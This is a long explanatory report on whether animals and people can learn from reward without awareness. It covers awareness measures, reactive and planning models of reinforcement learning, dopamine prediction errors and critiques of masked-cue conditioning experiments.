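# Can an Agent Learn from Reward Without Being Aware of It? Reactive Learning, Planning by Simulation and the Evidence from Animals and Humans

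## What it means to learn from reward without being aware of it

Reward learning is a change in behaviour that happens because the behaviour has been rewarded. The textbook case is a hungry rat in a small box with a lever on one wall. The rat leans on the lever by accident, and a food pellet drops into a tray. After a few more such accidents, it presses often and apparently on purpose. To learn this, the rat may have to consciously taste the pellet, notice its paw on the lever and understand that pressing brings food. Or it may need no awareness of any of this, and food may just strengthen whatever the animal did a moment earlier, much as exercise strengthens a muscle whether or not anyone is thinking about it.

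A reward is an outcome that makes the behaviour leading to it more likely, and a punishment is an outcome, such as a shock, that makes the behaviour leading to it less likely. Pleasure is not part of the definition of reward. The pellet may well taste good to the rat, but that is a separate claim, and including pleasure in the definition would rule out unfelt reward before anyone had looked for it. Suppose that pressing the lever delivers a pellet only while a lamp above it is on. The lamp is then a cue, meaning a stimulus that signals which outcome an action will bring, or that an outcome is coming. The relation between lamp, press and pellet is the reward rule, which researchers usually call a "contingency".

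The rat's learning is instrumental, which means that the outcome depends on what the learner does. In Pavlovian learning, the learner picks up that one stimulus predicts another, and its behaviour doesn't affect the outcome. A dog that hears a bell before every meal comes to salivate at the bell, but it gets the meal whether or not it salivates. This kind of learning is poor evidence of consciousness. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of which behaviours could show that fish feel pain, list reports of Pavlovian learning in sleeping people and in cats without a midbrain or forebrain.

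Instrumental learning is more contested, partly because the term is broad. Many writers treat "operant conditioning" as a synonym, but Mason and Lavery use "instrumental" for adjusting an innate response, such as how long an animal holds up a leg, and "operant" for acquiring an arbitrary new one, such as pressing a lever. They find the evidence for learning without consciousness much weaker for operant learning than for instrumental learning.

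### Four things a learner may be unaware of

"Learning without awareness" sounds like one claim, but it is at least four, depending on what the learner has missed.

One thing a learner may be unaware of is the cue. For example, an employee learns to bring requests to her manager on days when the manager is in a good mood. She recognizes those days from something in the manager's face, but she could not say what it is, and she may not know that she is looking at the manager's face for it.

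A learner can also be unaware of her own action. Over a term, a lecturer drifts towards the side of the room where the students nod. She sees the nodding and enjoys it, but has no idea that she has moved. Something similar happens in the laboratory when people learn to move against an artificial force field, though they are learning from their errors, not from a reward. According to *Dual-process theories and consciousness* (Shea and Frith, 2016), part of the adjustment they make is automatic and they are not conscious of making it.

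The reward itself can also go unnoticed. For example, a man might come to prefer one of two cafés because its coffee is stronger, without ever feeling the effect of the caffeine.

Finally, a person can be unaware of the rule that links an action to its reward. Suppose an office has two lifts, and the left one usually comes sooner. A worker who has been there for years walks to the left one. He sees both lifts, knows which one he is walking to and is glad when it comes quickly, but he has never connected his choice of lift with the shorter wait. If a colleague asked him which lift is faster, he wouldn't know.

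Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. Some experiments hide the cue by masking, flashing an image briefly between patterns so that the viewer does not consciously see it. The participant typically sees the money he wins, knows which button he pressed, and has heard from the experimenter that pressing sometimes wins and sometimes loses. If his choices improve, he did not need to see the cue consciously, but this does not show whether he could have learned without noticing the money or without the instructions. Mason and Lavery complain that nobody knows whether participants in the masking studies they review could have learned to press the button from scratch, and they doubt it.

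The worker at the lifts is the opposite case. He can see everything except the rule, so his ignorance of it is no evidence about what he could learn from lifts he could not see. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from 32 researchers with quite different theories, reserves "unconscious processing" for a stimulus that the person cannot report, and uses "implicit" where the person sees the stimulus but is unaware of its effect on her. The distinction also affects how experiments are designed. Critics had objected to the older method of questioning people about the rule afterwards, mainly because they thought it relied too much on memory, so *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione and colleagues, 2008) used masked cues instead.

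### Awareness, experience and feeling

In this report, being aware of something means having conscious access to it, that is, being able to report it or use it deliberately. The idea goes back to the philosopher Ned Block. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), he calls a state access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. He distinguishes this from phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state. His examples are seeing, hearing, tasting and having pains.

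Sentience, as Mason and Lavery use the word, is narrower: it is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Some writers use the word for any experience at all, but Mason and Lavery's sense is the one that matters for ethics. For the rat, these concepts raise three separate questions: whether it can use the information that it has just eaten the pellet in deciding what to do, whether there is anything it is like to taste the pellet, and whether the taste is pleasant.

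Researchers disagree about how the first two are related. Under what Phillips calls sensory theories (*Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*), activity in the perceptual regions at the back of the brain can amount to experience without the frontal activity that access requires. Under cognitive theories, perceptual activity alone is preconscious at most. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, hope to unify the camps by reframing Block's distinction. Phillips expects this to convince few sensory theorists, because it in effect makes access a condition of awareness, which they deny.

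Experiments on people test access, so "she learned without awareness" means that she could not report the thing in question. She could still have experienced it. Awareness of one thing is also weak evidence of awareness of another, because the components of experience are separable. Mason and Lavery point out that people who cannot feel pain still see, hear and enjoy their food. So an animal that consciously saw the lamp might still feel no pleasure from the pellet.

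### How researchers test awareness in people

The obvious way to test for awareness is open report, which means asking people what they saw or whether they noticed a pattern. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) lists the problems with this method. People forget what they noticed earlier, or have a vague impression that they don't think is worth mentioning. They also confabulate, justifying a choice with knowledge they never had. And the experimenter may ask about the wrong thing. A participant who is winning with a rough rule of his own will seem unaware of what he is doing if he is asked only about the official rule.

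There is also the criterion problem. Given the same faint impression, a bold person says "I saw it" and a cautious one says "I didn't". Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. Suppose that an experimenter shows an image on half of the trials and asks each time whether there was one. The measure of sensitivity, d-prime, is

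d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of "yes" answers when there was an image, the false-alarm rate is the share of "yes" answers when there was none, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve (z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, z of 16% is about −1). A bold observer with 84% hits and 50% false alarms has a d-prime of about 1. A cautious observer with 50% hits and 16% false alarms also has a d-prime of about 1. They see equally well, yet the cautious one denies seeing half of the images. An observer who cannot tell image from no image has a d-prime of zero, however often she says yes.

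In forced-choice discrimination, the experimenter asks "was it tilted left or right?", insists on an answer, and calculates d-prime by treating one of the two options as the signal. The method is attractive because nobody has to decide whether a faint impression counts as seeing, but Stockart and colleagues describe errors in both directions. If the test comes at the end of a long session, tired participants may score at chance on images they saw perfectly well an hour before. If it asks about too fine a detail (was the face male or female?), people who saw the eyes can also score at chance. Both problems lead the experimenter to overestimate what people do unconsciously, and *Increasing power for detecting awareness* (Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues, 2026) shows that too little statistical power has the same effect. Experimenters can also underestimate it. If unconscious processing can nudge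 someone towards the right answer, a d-prime above zero does not prove awareness.

Confidence ratings are meant to detect that situation. In the 1880s Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow, acting as their own participants, felt two slightly different pressures on a finger, guessed which was stronger and rated their preference for that answer from 0 to 3. Even when the rating was 0, meaning that as far as they could tell they were purely guessing, they were right well over half the time. But confidence is an imperfect measure of experience. Jimenez and colleagues note that people can distrust an experience they had, or feel confident without having had one. The most common alternative is to ask about the experience directly, using the four-step Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from "no experience" through a brief glimpse and an almost clear image to a clear one. The answers still depend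 on where each person sets the threshold for reporting an experience.

In wagering, the participant bets on her answer, say £1 or £2. If she answers above chance but bets no more on her right answers than on her wrong ones, she is apparently unaware of what she knows. The money is meant to draw out hunches that people would otherwise keep to themselves. But bets also depend on how people feel about losing money, a confound that *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* examines. A loss-averse person bets low on an answer she half believes and so looks less aware than she is. In the experiment reported in *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, the researchers tried to counter this by telling participants that they could bet high every time but not low every time. Jimenez and colleagues report a comparison of visibility ratings, confidence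 ratings and bets on matching four-point scales. Visibility ratings tracked performance best and bets worst, though in a later study, when participants gave the rating before their answer, confidence ratings tracked performance best.

Under a lenient criterion, a person is unaware of a stimulus if she says she saw nothing. A strict criterion also requires her forced choices to be at chance. The two criteria can classify the same trial differently. In *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024) flashed animal names for 58 milliseconds between masks and asked 40 students whether each animal was larger or smaller than a shoebox. On trials where the students said they had seen nothing, they were right 58.0% of the time, with chance at 50%. They were therefore unaware of those words by the lenient criterion but not by the strict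 one.

Micher and colleagues side with the students' reports, and they have an argument for it. On other trials the students classified a second, visible animal name that followed the hidden one. A hidden name they had clearly seen sped up a matching response by nearly 30 milliseconds, among fast and slow responses alike. A name they rated as unseen helped by 10 milliseconds among the fast responses and not at all among the slow ones. If the "unseen" names had really been seen and mislabelled, they should have helped on slow responses too. This is decent evidence, but it is indirect, since it comes from trials with a different task, and there is an awkward detail: names that the students rated as a glimpse had no effect at either speed. (Micher and colleagues suspect blinks and lapses of attention.)

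They also repeat an objection to the strict criterion that is hard to answer: a blindfold would guarantee chance performance, but it would also abolish any unconscious effect. Phillips thinks there is no theory-neutral way to decide whether people who score above chance but deny seeing are aware. His main example is blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual cortex point to or name things they say they cannot see. Many researchers consider this unconscious perception, while Phillips and other critics consider it weak conscious experience that falls below a cautious criterion for reporting. "Unaware" therefore means little until one knows which criterion the experimenter applied. Stockart and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of measure where feasible.

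### The reactive learner and the planner

Suppose a driver has taken the same road home for years, and this morning she read that it is closed today. At the junction she turns into it anyway. Her stored tendency to turn has not changed, because turning there has always got her home. This is reactive control, which means choosing by stored values or responses without working out the consequences at the moment of choice. On another day, the same driver might plan instead. She would use an internal model of the roads to work out that she would reach a barrier and have to turn round, so she would drive on to the next exit. When she plans, a single piece of news is enough to change what she does.

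Shea and Frith describe reactive choice as "computation-light but learning-heavy", meaning that it takes little thought now because it draws on a long history of feedback. They also warn against confusing whether a process runs automatically with whether the information it uses is conscious. The driver who turns into the closed road sees the junction and could tell a passenger about the closure if asked, but she does not use that awareness when she turns. So everyday absent-mindedness does not show that people can learn from reward without being aware of the cue or the reward. Nor does the fact that planning usually feels conscious show that it has to be, since people can remember only the planning they noticed.

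Two questions remain. The first is whether reward can shape behaviour without awareness. An answer has to specify what the learner was unaware of (the cue, the action, the reward or the rule) and by which criterion. The second is whether awareness becomes necessary when the learner plans. This needs separate treatment because the same behaviour can have different causes. The rat may press the lever because pressing has been rewarded, or because it expects a pellet and wants one, and an observer cannot tell which from the press alone. Shea and Frith think that consciousness may make some kinds of thinking easier without being necessary for any of them. A clear example of planning without awareness would therefore refute the claim that planning requires awareness, but leave open whether awareness helps.

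## How a reactive learner and a planner use reward

The idea that an animal might repeat an action only because it has been rewarded for it goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. He shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open from the inside, for example by turning a button, and fed them when they got out. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) summarized the results of such experiments as the law of effect. The connection between a situation and a response gets stronger when satisfaction closely follows the response, which makes the animal more likely to respond the same way next time, and gets weaker when discomfort follows.

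Thorndike defined "satisfaction" by behaviour. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about or keep. So if a cat keeps going back to a dish of fish, the fish is satisfying by definition, whatever the cat feels.

Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, stresses that for Thorndike the satisfaction is not part of what the animal learns, a point he thinks psychologists often miss. The food only strengthens the connection between the box and turning the button. The cat comes to feel like turning the button when it is in the box, without coming to expect food. Thorndike thought this process was automatic and, in people, often unconscious.

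Thorndike still thought that the animal's state of mind mattered. He thought that a cat that happened to push the button with its nose while busy clawing at a gap would learn less from its escape than one that was attending to what its nose was doing. He also expected a cat to learn quickly if the door opened one second after it turned the button, but almost certainly never to learn if the door took 500 seconds to open.

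### How a reactive learner stores value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how a program can learn from reward. Its "model-free" methods are, as Kool, Cushman and Gershman put it in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, roughly a form of Thorndike's law. The learner keeps a number, called a value, for each action in each situation. The value is an estimate of how much reward the action brings, and the learner corrects it after every outcome:

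new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single outcome moves the value. Take a rat that has never pressed a lever, so that its value for pressing is 0. Let a pellet count as a reward of 1, and let the learning rate be 0.5. If each of its first three presses brings a pellet, this happens:

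| Press | Old value | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The pellets are identical, but each one raises the value less than the one before because the rat's estimate is already closer to the actual reward. If a fourth press brought no pellet, the prediction error would be −0.875 and the value would drop to 0.4375.

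The rat needs the reward only for the update. When it next has to choose, it compares its stored values, say 0.875 for the lever and 0.2 for a chain hanging from the ceiling, and chooses the lever. It doesn't have to remember the pellets or expect another one. It couldn't work out from the number what the reward had been, either. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, by O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, points out that a value learned from prediction errors does not include the identity of the reward. Three drops of sugar water, if each also counted as 1, would have left the same 0.875.

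A reactive learner needs some signal of reward when the reward arrives, and it may or may not be aware of the reward then. When it later chooses an action, it doesn't need to represent the reward, so there may be nothing about the reward for it to be aware of.

The same method works when the reward is several steps away. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain that the learner counts the stored value of the situation it reaches as part of the outcome. Suppose the rat, after its three pellets, has to run down a corridor to get to the lever. The corridor contains no food, but it leads to a place worth 0.875. The first run therefore produces a prediction error of 0.875, and the value of running rises from 0 to 0.4375. Over many trials, value spreads back from the pellet to the earliest step that leads to it.

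### How a planner works out value

Thorndike's great opponent on this point was Edward Tolman, who thought that animals learn which actions lead to which outcomes and combine this knowledge into a "cognitive map". A planner in Tolman's sense does not need a stored value for pressing the lever. It works one out when it has to choose:

value of an action = sum over the possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its present worth)

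Suppose a planning rat has learned that pressing brings a pellet nine times out of ten and nothing the rest of the time. If a pellet is worth 1 to it, pressing is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Now suppose that somebody feeds the rat pellets in another cage and then makes it ill, so that a pellet is worth nothing to it any more. The planner's value for pressing becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0, and it can leave the lever alone without trying it even once. The reactive learner still holds 0.875. The illness had nothing to do with the lever, and the update rule changes the value of pressing only when the rat presses and something follows. So it goes back to the lever, and it will have to press and get nothing of worth several times before the value comes down. (Devaluation tests on animals and people look for exactly this difference.)

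Even a slightly cleverer reactive learner could not correct its number on hearing the news. As Drummond and Niv explain, the stored value is a total, and the learner has not kept the parts. Suppose someone's walk home has a value of 5 because she passes a bakery worth 2 and a park worth 3. If the bakery closes, the value should fall to 3, but a learner that has stored only the 5 cannot tell how much to subtract.

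### What each method costs

Reactive choice is fast because the learner only has to look up a few numbers and pick the largest. Planning takes longer, and the work grows very quickly with the number of steps. With two possible actions at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of ten steps and more than a million of twenty. In an example from O'Doherty and colleagues, a predator stalking its prey has time to plan, but the prey could be dead before it finished planning its escape.

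Planning also requires more memory, because the planner has to store what leads to what and keep track of the possible futures while it compares them. Errors in its model also compound with each step. If the model has a 90% chance of being right about each step, and the errors are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of being right about all of a ten-step sequence.

A reactive learner acts quickly, but it needs many trials to learn accurate values and many more when the world changes. A planner can adjust as soon as it learns of the change, as a driver can choose another route once she reads that her road is closed.

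So neither method is better in every situation, and Drummond and Niv describe a proposal for how a brain might divide the work between them. Each system would estimate a value and how certain that estimate is, and the brain would use the more certain estimate for each decision. They compare this to chess, where experts in the middle of a game rarely calculate many moves ahead and instead rely on knowing which positions tend to be good, such as those that control the centre. Near the end, when fewer continuations are left, they work through them.

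### Cases that blur the line

The first case is Dyna, a method that the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. A Dyna learner chooses actions by their stored values, like any reactive learner. It uses its model of the world only between choices, when it recalls a past action, simulates what would follow, and updates the action's stored value as though this had really happened.

Suppose the rat that values the lever at 0.875 has since become ill from the pellets. If its model includes that the pellets are now worthless, each simulated press halves the lever's value, first to 0.4375, then to about 0.22 and then to about 0.11. When the rat next sees the lever, it leaves it alone. At that moment it is only looking up a low stored value, though its behavior looks like planning.

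Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, looked for something like this in students who played a game for small amounts of money. The students first learned that picture A led to a green screen and picture B to a blue one. They then chose between the pictures for money, without going on to the second screen. A paid 2 cents and B paid 1, and they soon chose B only about 12% of the time. Next they played only the second screens, and learned that the blue one paid 10 or 25 cents while the green one paid 1 or 2. Finally they chose between A and B again, without seeing what they earned.

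In this last phase only the first-screen payments counted, so A was still the better choice. A purely reactive learner would have stuck with A because it had never reached the blue screen's money from B in one run. A correct planner would also have stuck with A, because the second screen no longer mattered. But the students shifted toward B, now choosing it 56% of the time. Dyna predicts this, since simulated trips from B to the blue screen would have raised B's stored value.

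Other students had to count tones while they learned about the second screens, which presumably left them less capacity for simulation. They chose B less often, 41% of the time. In another experiment everyone counted tones, but half of the students then rested for three minutes, listening to music, before the final phase. Those who rested chose B 54% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't. Counting tones during the final phase itself made no detectable difference, which suggests that the students had already changed the values they gave their options and were not planning on the spot.

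The experiments are clever, but the effects of tone counting and rest only just reached statistical significance, and Gershman and colleagues accept that other versions of the reactive and planning models could probably produce the same results. The results also don't show that people do this without awareness, since students may well have spent the three-minute rest consciously thinking about the blue screen.

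The successor representation is a second method that falls between reactive choice and planning. For each action, the learner stores a prediction of which situations will follow and how often, usually giving less weight to later ones. To choose an action, it multiplies the predicted visits to each situation by that situation's current reward and adds up the results. Suppose the rat has stored that a press leads to 0.9 pellets on average. When pellets become worthless, its value for pressing immediately falls to 0.9 × 0 = 0, as the planner's does, but without simulating anything.

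A planner and a successor learner respond differently when the route to an outcome changes but the outcome's value does not. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever opens a door to a corridor with pellets at the end. An experimenter then puts the rat directly into the corridor, which now leads to an empty room. A planner can combine the two facts and stop pressing. A successor learner still predicts that pressing leads to pellets until it goes through the whole sequence again or replays it. Both can stop working for a food that has lost its value, so an animal that does this has not necessarily simulated anything. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, suggest that goal-directed choice may be a continuum of "model-basedness" rather than one algorithm, and the successor representation would fall somewhere in the middle.

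The third case is a challenge to the reactive side. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, propose that habits contain no values at all. In their model, taking an action in some situation directly strengthens the tendency to take it there again, however things turn out. One can write a rule of this kind in the same form as before:

new strength = old strength + learning rate × (1 if the learner took the action, or 0 if it did not − old strength)

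With a learning rate of 0.5, three presses take the strength from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. These numbers are the same as in the table, but the rule does not include reward. Reward still matters, because a second system learns values and steers the animal towards rewarded actions. The habit system then strengthens whichever actions the animal repeats. In one simulation that Miller and colleagues describe, a learner has two actions, and only the first is ever rewarded. After 1,000 trials, the reward moves to the second action. The value system soon favours the second action, but the habit system still favours the first until the learner has chosen the second consistently for some time.

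The proposal revives Thorndike's abandoned law of exercise, which held that repetition alone strengthens a response. Around 1930 he tested it by asking blindfolded people to draw hundreds of four-inch lines with no feedback. According to Hearst, the lengths they had drawn most often at the start did not become dominant, and Thorndike admitted that he had been wrong. He still allowed that repetition might play a small part, which fits a more recent experiment reported in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. People's past choices made them more likely to choose the same thing again whatever the reward, though reward had a larger effect.

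If Miller and colleagues are right, "learning from reward" covers both a value system that responds to the reward itself and a habit system that responds only to what the animal did. The habit system could therefore work without any information about the reward, and awareness of the reward could affect a habit only by influencing the choices that built it.

### Prediction errors in the brain

Brains seem to compute prediction errors. According to O'Doherty and colleagues, Wolfram Schultz and his co-workers found in 1997 that brief bursts of activity in neurons that release dopamine signal the difference between the expected and the actual reward. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes how this could produce learning. An unexpected reward raises dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, and the dopamine strengthens connections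 that were active just before the reward. Thorndike had a similar idea, although he could only guess at the mechanism.

More recent work shows that dopamine neurons signal errors about actions as well as reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. In the lower front part of the striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, it behaved like the error in the habit rule above, which is the difference between the action the mouse took and how strongly the sound predicted that action. The signal in the tail shrank as the mice learned and grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound. It did not respond when a reward was bigger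 or smaller than expected.

When the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain as a mouse made its choice, the mouse came to favour movements towards the opposite side over the session. But in a separate test, mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation. So a brain signal can strengthen a behaviour without any sign that the animal likes or dislikes the signal. However, this was a signal for repetition, and Greenstreet and colleagues found that a simulated learner with only this signal kept going left and right at random, as it had at the start, and never mastered the task without the reward signal as well.

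*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues that had not yet been followed by any reward. A planner needs to learn which neutral events follow others to build its model, so dopamine signals alone don't identify a reactive learner.

### From the algorithm to the animal

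The value-learning rule takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition. A pocket calculator can do all three, and hardly anyone thinks calculators are aware of anything. This may suggest that a rat does not need awareness to learn by this rule.

A simple machine that follows the rule, such as the calculator, is a counterexample to the claim that learning from reward is impossible in principle without awareness. But it doesn't show how a rat or a person learns from reward. A thermostat keeps a room warm without feeling cold, yet a man who gets up to turn on the heating may well do so because he feels cold.

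The argument also has a more specific gap, because the rule depends on information that an animal isn't given. A programmer tells the program what the situation is, which action it has just taken and how much the outcome was worth, but a rat has to work these out for itself. Before the pellet drops, it has smelled the sawdust, heard the fan, scratched its ear and leaned on the lever, and its brain has to identify the lever as the cause. Thorndike's remark about the cat's nose suggests that attention helps with this. Attention is not the same as awareness, but awareness might help too, or some brains might even need it. An animal with such a brain would need awareness to learn, even though the arithmetic itself would be unconscious.

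The argument also proves too much, because it applies equally to planning. The planner's rule uses only multiplication and addition, and a chess program can plan many moves ahead. If an algorithm that runs on a calculator showed that animals need no awareness to learn values, then a chess program would show that people need none to plan, and neither question would need investigating.

Prediction errors in a brain do not show whether the animal is aware of the reward. The brains of Greenstreet's thirsty mice signalled when a water reward was better than expected, but they could have produced that signal whether or not the mice consciously tasted the water. To find out whether learning requires awareness, researchers have to keep the learner from becoming aware of the cue, the reward or the rule, and see whether it still learns.

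## Experiments that hide the cue

The cue is the easiest of these to hide, because researchers can mask it. In the usual experiment, the participant decides after each masked symbol whether to gamble, and then sees whether he has won or lost. If he starts to gamble more often after the symbols that predict a win, he has learned about symbols he says he never saw.

### The first masked gamble

The first report of such learning was *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*. Pessiglione and colleagues put 20 people in a brain scanner and flashed abstract symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds, with a scrambled pattern before and after each one. When a question mark then appeared, participants had three seconds to press a button or not. One response never won or lost money. The other was a gamble that won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another, and did neither after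 a third. Half of the participants gambled by pressing and the other half by not pressing.

The masks hid only the symbol. Participants could see the outcome of every trial, shown as a coin for a win, a crossed-out coin for a loss, or a grey square for nothing. The researchers also told them that the outcome of a gamble would depend on the symbol behind the masks, and encouraged them to follow their intuition. So participants only had to learn which hidden symbols to gamble on.

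To check that the masks hid the symbols, the researchers flashed two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked whether the participant noticed any difference. In 120 such trials after the gambling, people were right 48% of the time, with a d-prime of 0.08. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. When the participants later saw the symbols without masks, none reported having seen any before.

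The participants still learned something. By the end they chose correctly 63% of the time, and they earned £7.50 on average, whereas guessing would have earned nothing. The £7.50 seems to be for one session of 120 trials. They won £24.30 from the winning symbol and avoided losing £23.20 on the losing one, so if each symbol appeared 40 times, they lost £16.80, which leaves £7.50. A perfect player would have made £40. When asked which symbols they liked, the participants also ranked the winning ones above the losing ones.

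Pessiglione and colleagues then fitted a reactive learner to these choices. It used the value rule from the last section, with a learning rate of 0.1, and turned the value of a symbol into a chance of gambling:

chance of gambling = 1 / (1 + e^(−value / 0.9))

The 0.9 sets how random the choices are. Each symbol started with a value of 0.1, which gives a 53% chance of gambling. One win raised the value to 0.19 and the chance to 55%. This learner would gamble on a symbol only 75% of the time even if the symbol had reached its full value of 1.

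In the scans, activity in the lower front part of the striatum followed the model's values when a symbol flashed and its prediction errors when the coin appeared. In the people who won the most, visual areas also came to respond differently to winning and losing symbols. These results are evidence that the participants' brains distinguished the symbols, but not that the participants were unaware of them. Pessiglione and colleagues note that earlier studies had found the same pattern in the striatum with cues that people could see.

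### Other studies that found learning

Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, used arrows as cues. An arrow appeared for 10 milliseconds, and 30 milliseconds later a shape that fitted exactly around its outline took its place. The participants had already seen both arrows clearly and knew that one direction won money and the other lost it, but they couldn't see which way the arrow pointed on a given trial.

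Twenty-five people made 360 choices each. Among the 21 whom the researchers classed as unaware, gambling rose to about 65% after the winning arrow and fell to about 40% after the losing one. Counting gambles after the winning arrow as hits and gambles after the losing arrow as false alarms gives a d-prime of 0.45 for this learning. Only 13 of the 21 beat chance individually.

In a second experiment, with 25 other people, an oval flashed on the opposite side of the screen just before the arrow appeared and drew attention away from it. These people showed no learning (d-prime = −0.02). Mastropasqua and Turatto conclude that learning from an unseen cue requires attention but not awareness, which would fit Thorndike's remark about the cat's nose. But a reviewer suggested that the oval might have made the mask work better, so that less information about the arrow got through. The researchers think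 this is unlikely because the gap between arrow and mask was so short, but they admit they can't rule it out.

Pine and colleagues (2014) found a much smaller effect in *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates*. They analysed data from 40 people, who gambled one shekel at a time on masked Japanese characters and chose correctly 51.4% of the time overall and 52.8% in the second half of each block. Both figures are above chance, but the higher one means only about three more correct choices in a hundred than guessing would give.

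Their more striking claim is that people came to like the winning characters more. On the second day, the researchers changed the rule so that every character won and lost equally often. On the third day, they showed the characters openly and asked people to choose the ones they preferred. One group of 21 people chose the old winners over the old losers about twice as often as the reverse. The other 19, who had begun the second day with a short reminder of the masked characters, had no preference. Pine and colleagues think the reminder reopened the memory, so that the new rule could overwrite it.

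The evidence for this idea is thin. The test for the preference treated each choice as independent evidence, although every person made four choices and someone who happens to like one character will probably choose it repeatedly. There was also no trace of the learning in the gambles on the second or third day.

In *Nonconscious Learning From Crowded Sequences*, Atas, Faivre and colleagues (2014) hid symbols by crowding, which means placing other shapes so close to a symbol that the viewer can't identify it. Each cue was a sequence of symbols, so participants would have had to combine several symbols they couldn't identify. The paper reports that people learned which sequences won and which lost. But according to Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, the learning appeared only in response speed, with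 people reacting about 34 milliseconds faster to winning sequences but not choosing differently. Skora and colleagues add that crowding may leave people more aware of the cues than masking does, and that Atas and colleagues did not check awareness on every trial.

A separate set of experiments tests whether reward can improve people's vision for things they don't consciously see. In *Rewards Evoke Learning of Unconsciously Processed Visual Stimuli in Adult Humans*, Seitz, Kim and Watanabe (2009) gave people water while showing them gratings (patterns of stripes) that they could not consciously see. People became better at discriminating the patterns that had come with a reward, as Jessup and O'Doherty (2009) describe in their commentary *It was nice not seeing you*. Pascucci, Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015) found a similar effect with money in *Monetary Reward Modulates Task-Irrelevant Perceptual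 Learning for Invisible Stimuli*. Their participants worked on a task in the centre of the screen while invisible patterns appeared at the side. Participants' vision for these patterns improved more when they could earn more money on the central task.

Neither experiment is instrumental, because nothing the participants did in response to the hidden patterns affected the water or the money. *Dual mechanisms governing reward-driven perceptual learning* explains why researchers might pair a reward with a pattern and leave out the task. During a task, the effect of the reward is hard to separate from those of attention and of trying to reach a goal. So these results support the claim that a visible or tasted reward can change how the brain processes an unseen stimulus, but they don't show that anyone can learn how to respond to it.

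### Whether the participants were really unaware

The positive studies all depend on a test meant to show that people could not see the cue, and a weak test makes people look unaware. In *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018) apply this criticism, which they take from Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and David Shanks, to the first masked gamble. Each participant made 360 gambles but only 120 same-or-different judgements. With three times as much data on learning, the original researchers were more likely to detect slight learning than slight ability to see the cue. They also reported a one-tailed test for learning, which reaches significance more easily, and a two-tailed test for seeing.

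The d-prime of 0.08 in that study had a standard error of 0.20, so the true average could plausibly have been as high as about 0.5, which would be enough to make money in the gamble.

Judging whether two symbols differed was also harder than the gamble, because it required an impression of both symbols instead of one. Suppose that someone gets a faint impression of each symbol and can tell a winner from a loser 63% of the time. If he classifies the two symbols separately, he judges correctly whether they differ when both classifications are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.63² + 0.37², or about 53%, of the time. On a 120-trial test, his score would usually be statistically indistinguishable from chance.

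This problem is worse in the experiment by Pine and colleagues. A person who could tell the winning and losing characters apart 52.8% of the time would score about 50.2% on a same-or-different test, and the test in this experiment had only 60 trials. It also used characters that never appeared in the gamble. So the test could have detected people who saw the characters well, but not the few faint glimpses that would explain such a small effect.

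Removing people after the fact creates a different problem. Pessiglione and colleagues scanned 22 people and dropped two, who could describe parts of the symbols, had scored above chance on the awareness test and had won unusually large amounts. Mastropasqua and Turatto dropped seven of their 50 for scoring above chance. Such exclusions are meant to remove people who could see the cue, but they can miss some of them because a score on a short test is partly luck. Someone who can tell left from right 55% of the time will fail to reach significance on a 100-trial test more than four times in five. Such people stay in the sample as "unaware", some of them because they were unlucky on the test. If they took it again, their average score would rise towards that of the whole group. This is regression to the mean, and Reber and colleagues cite Shanks as a critic of this kind of selection.

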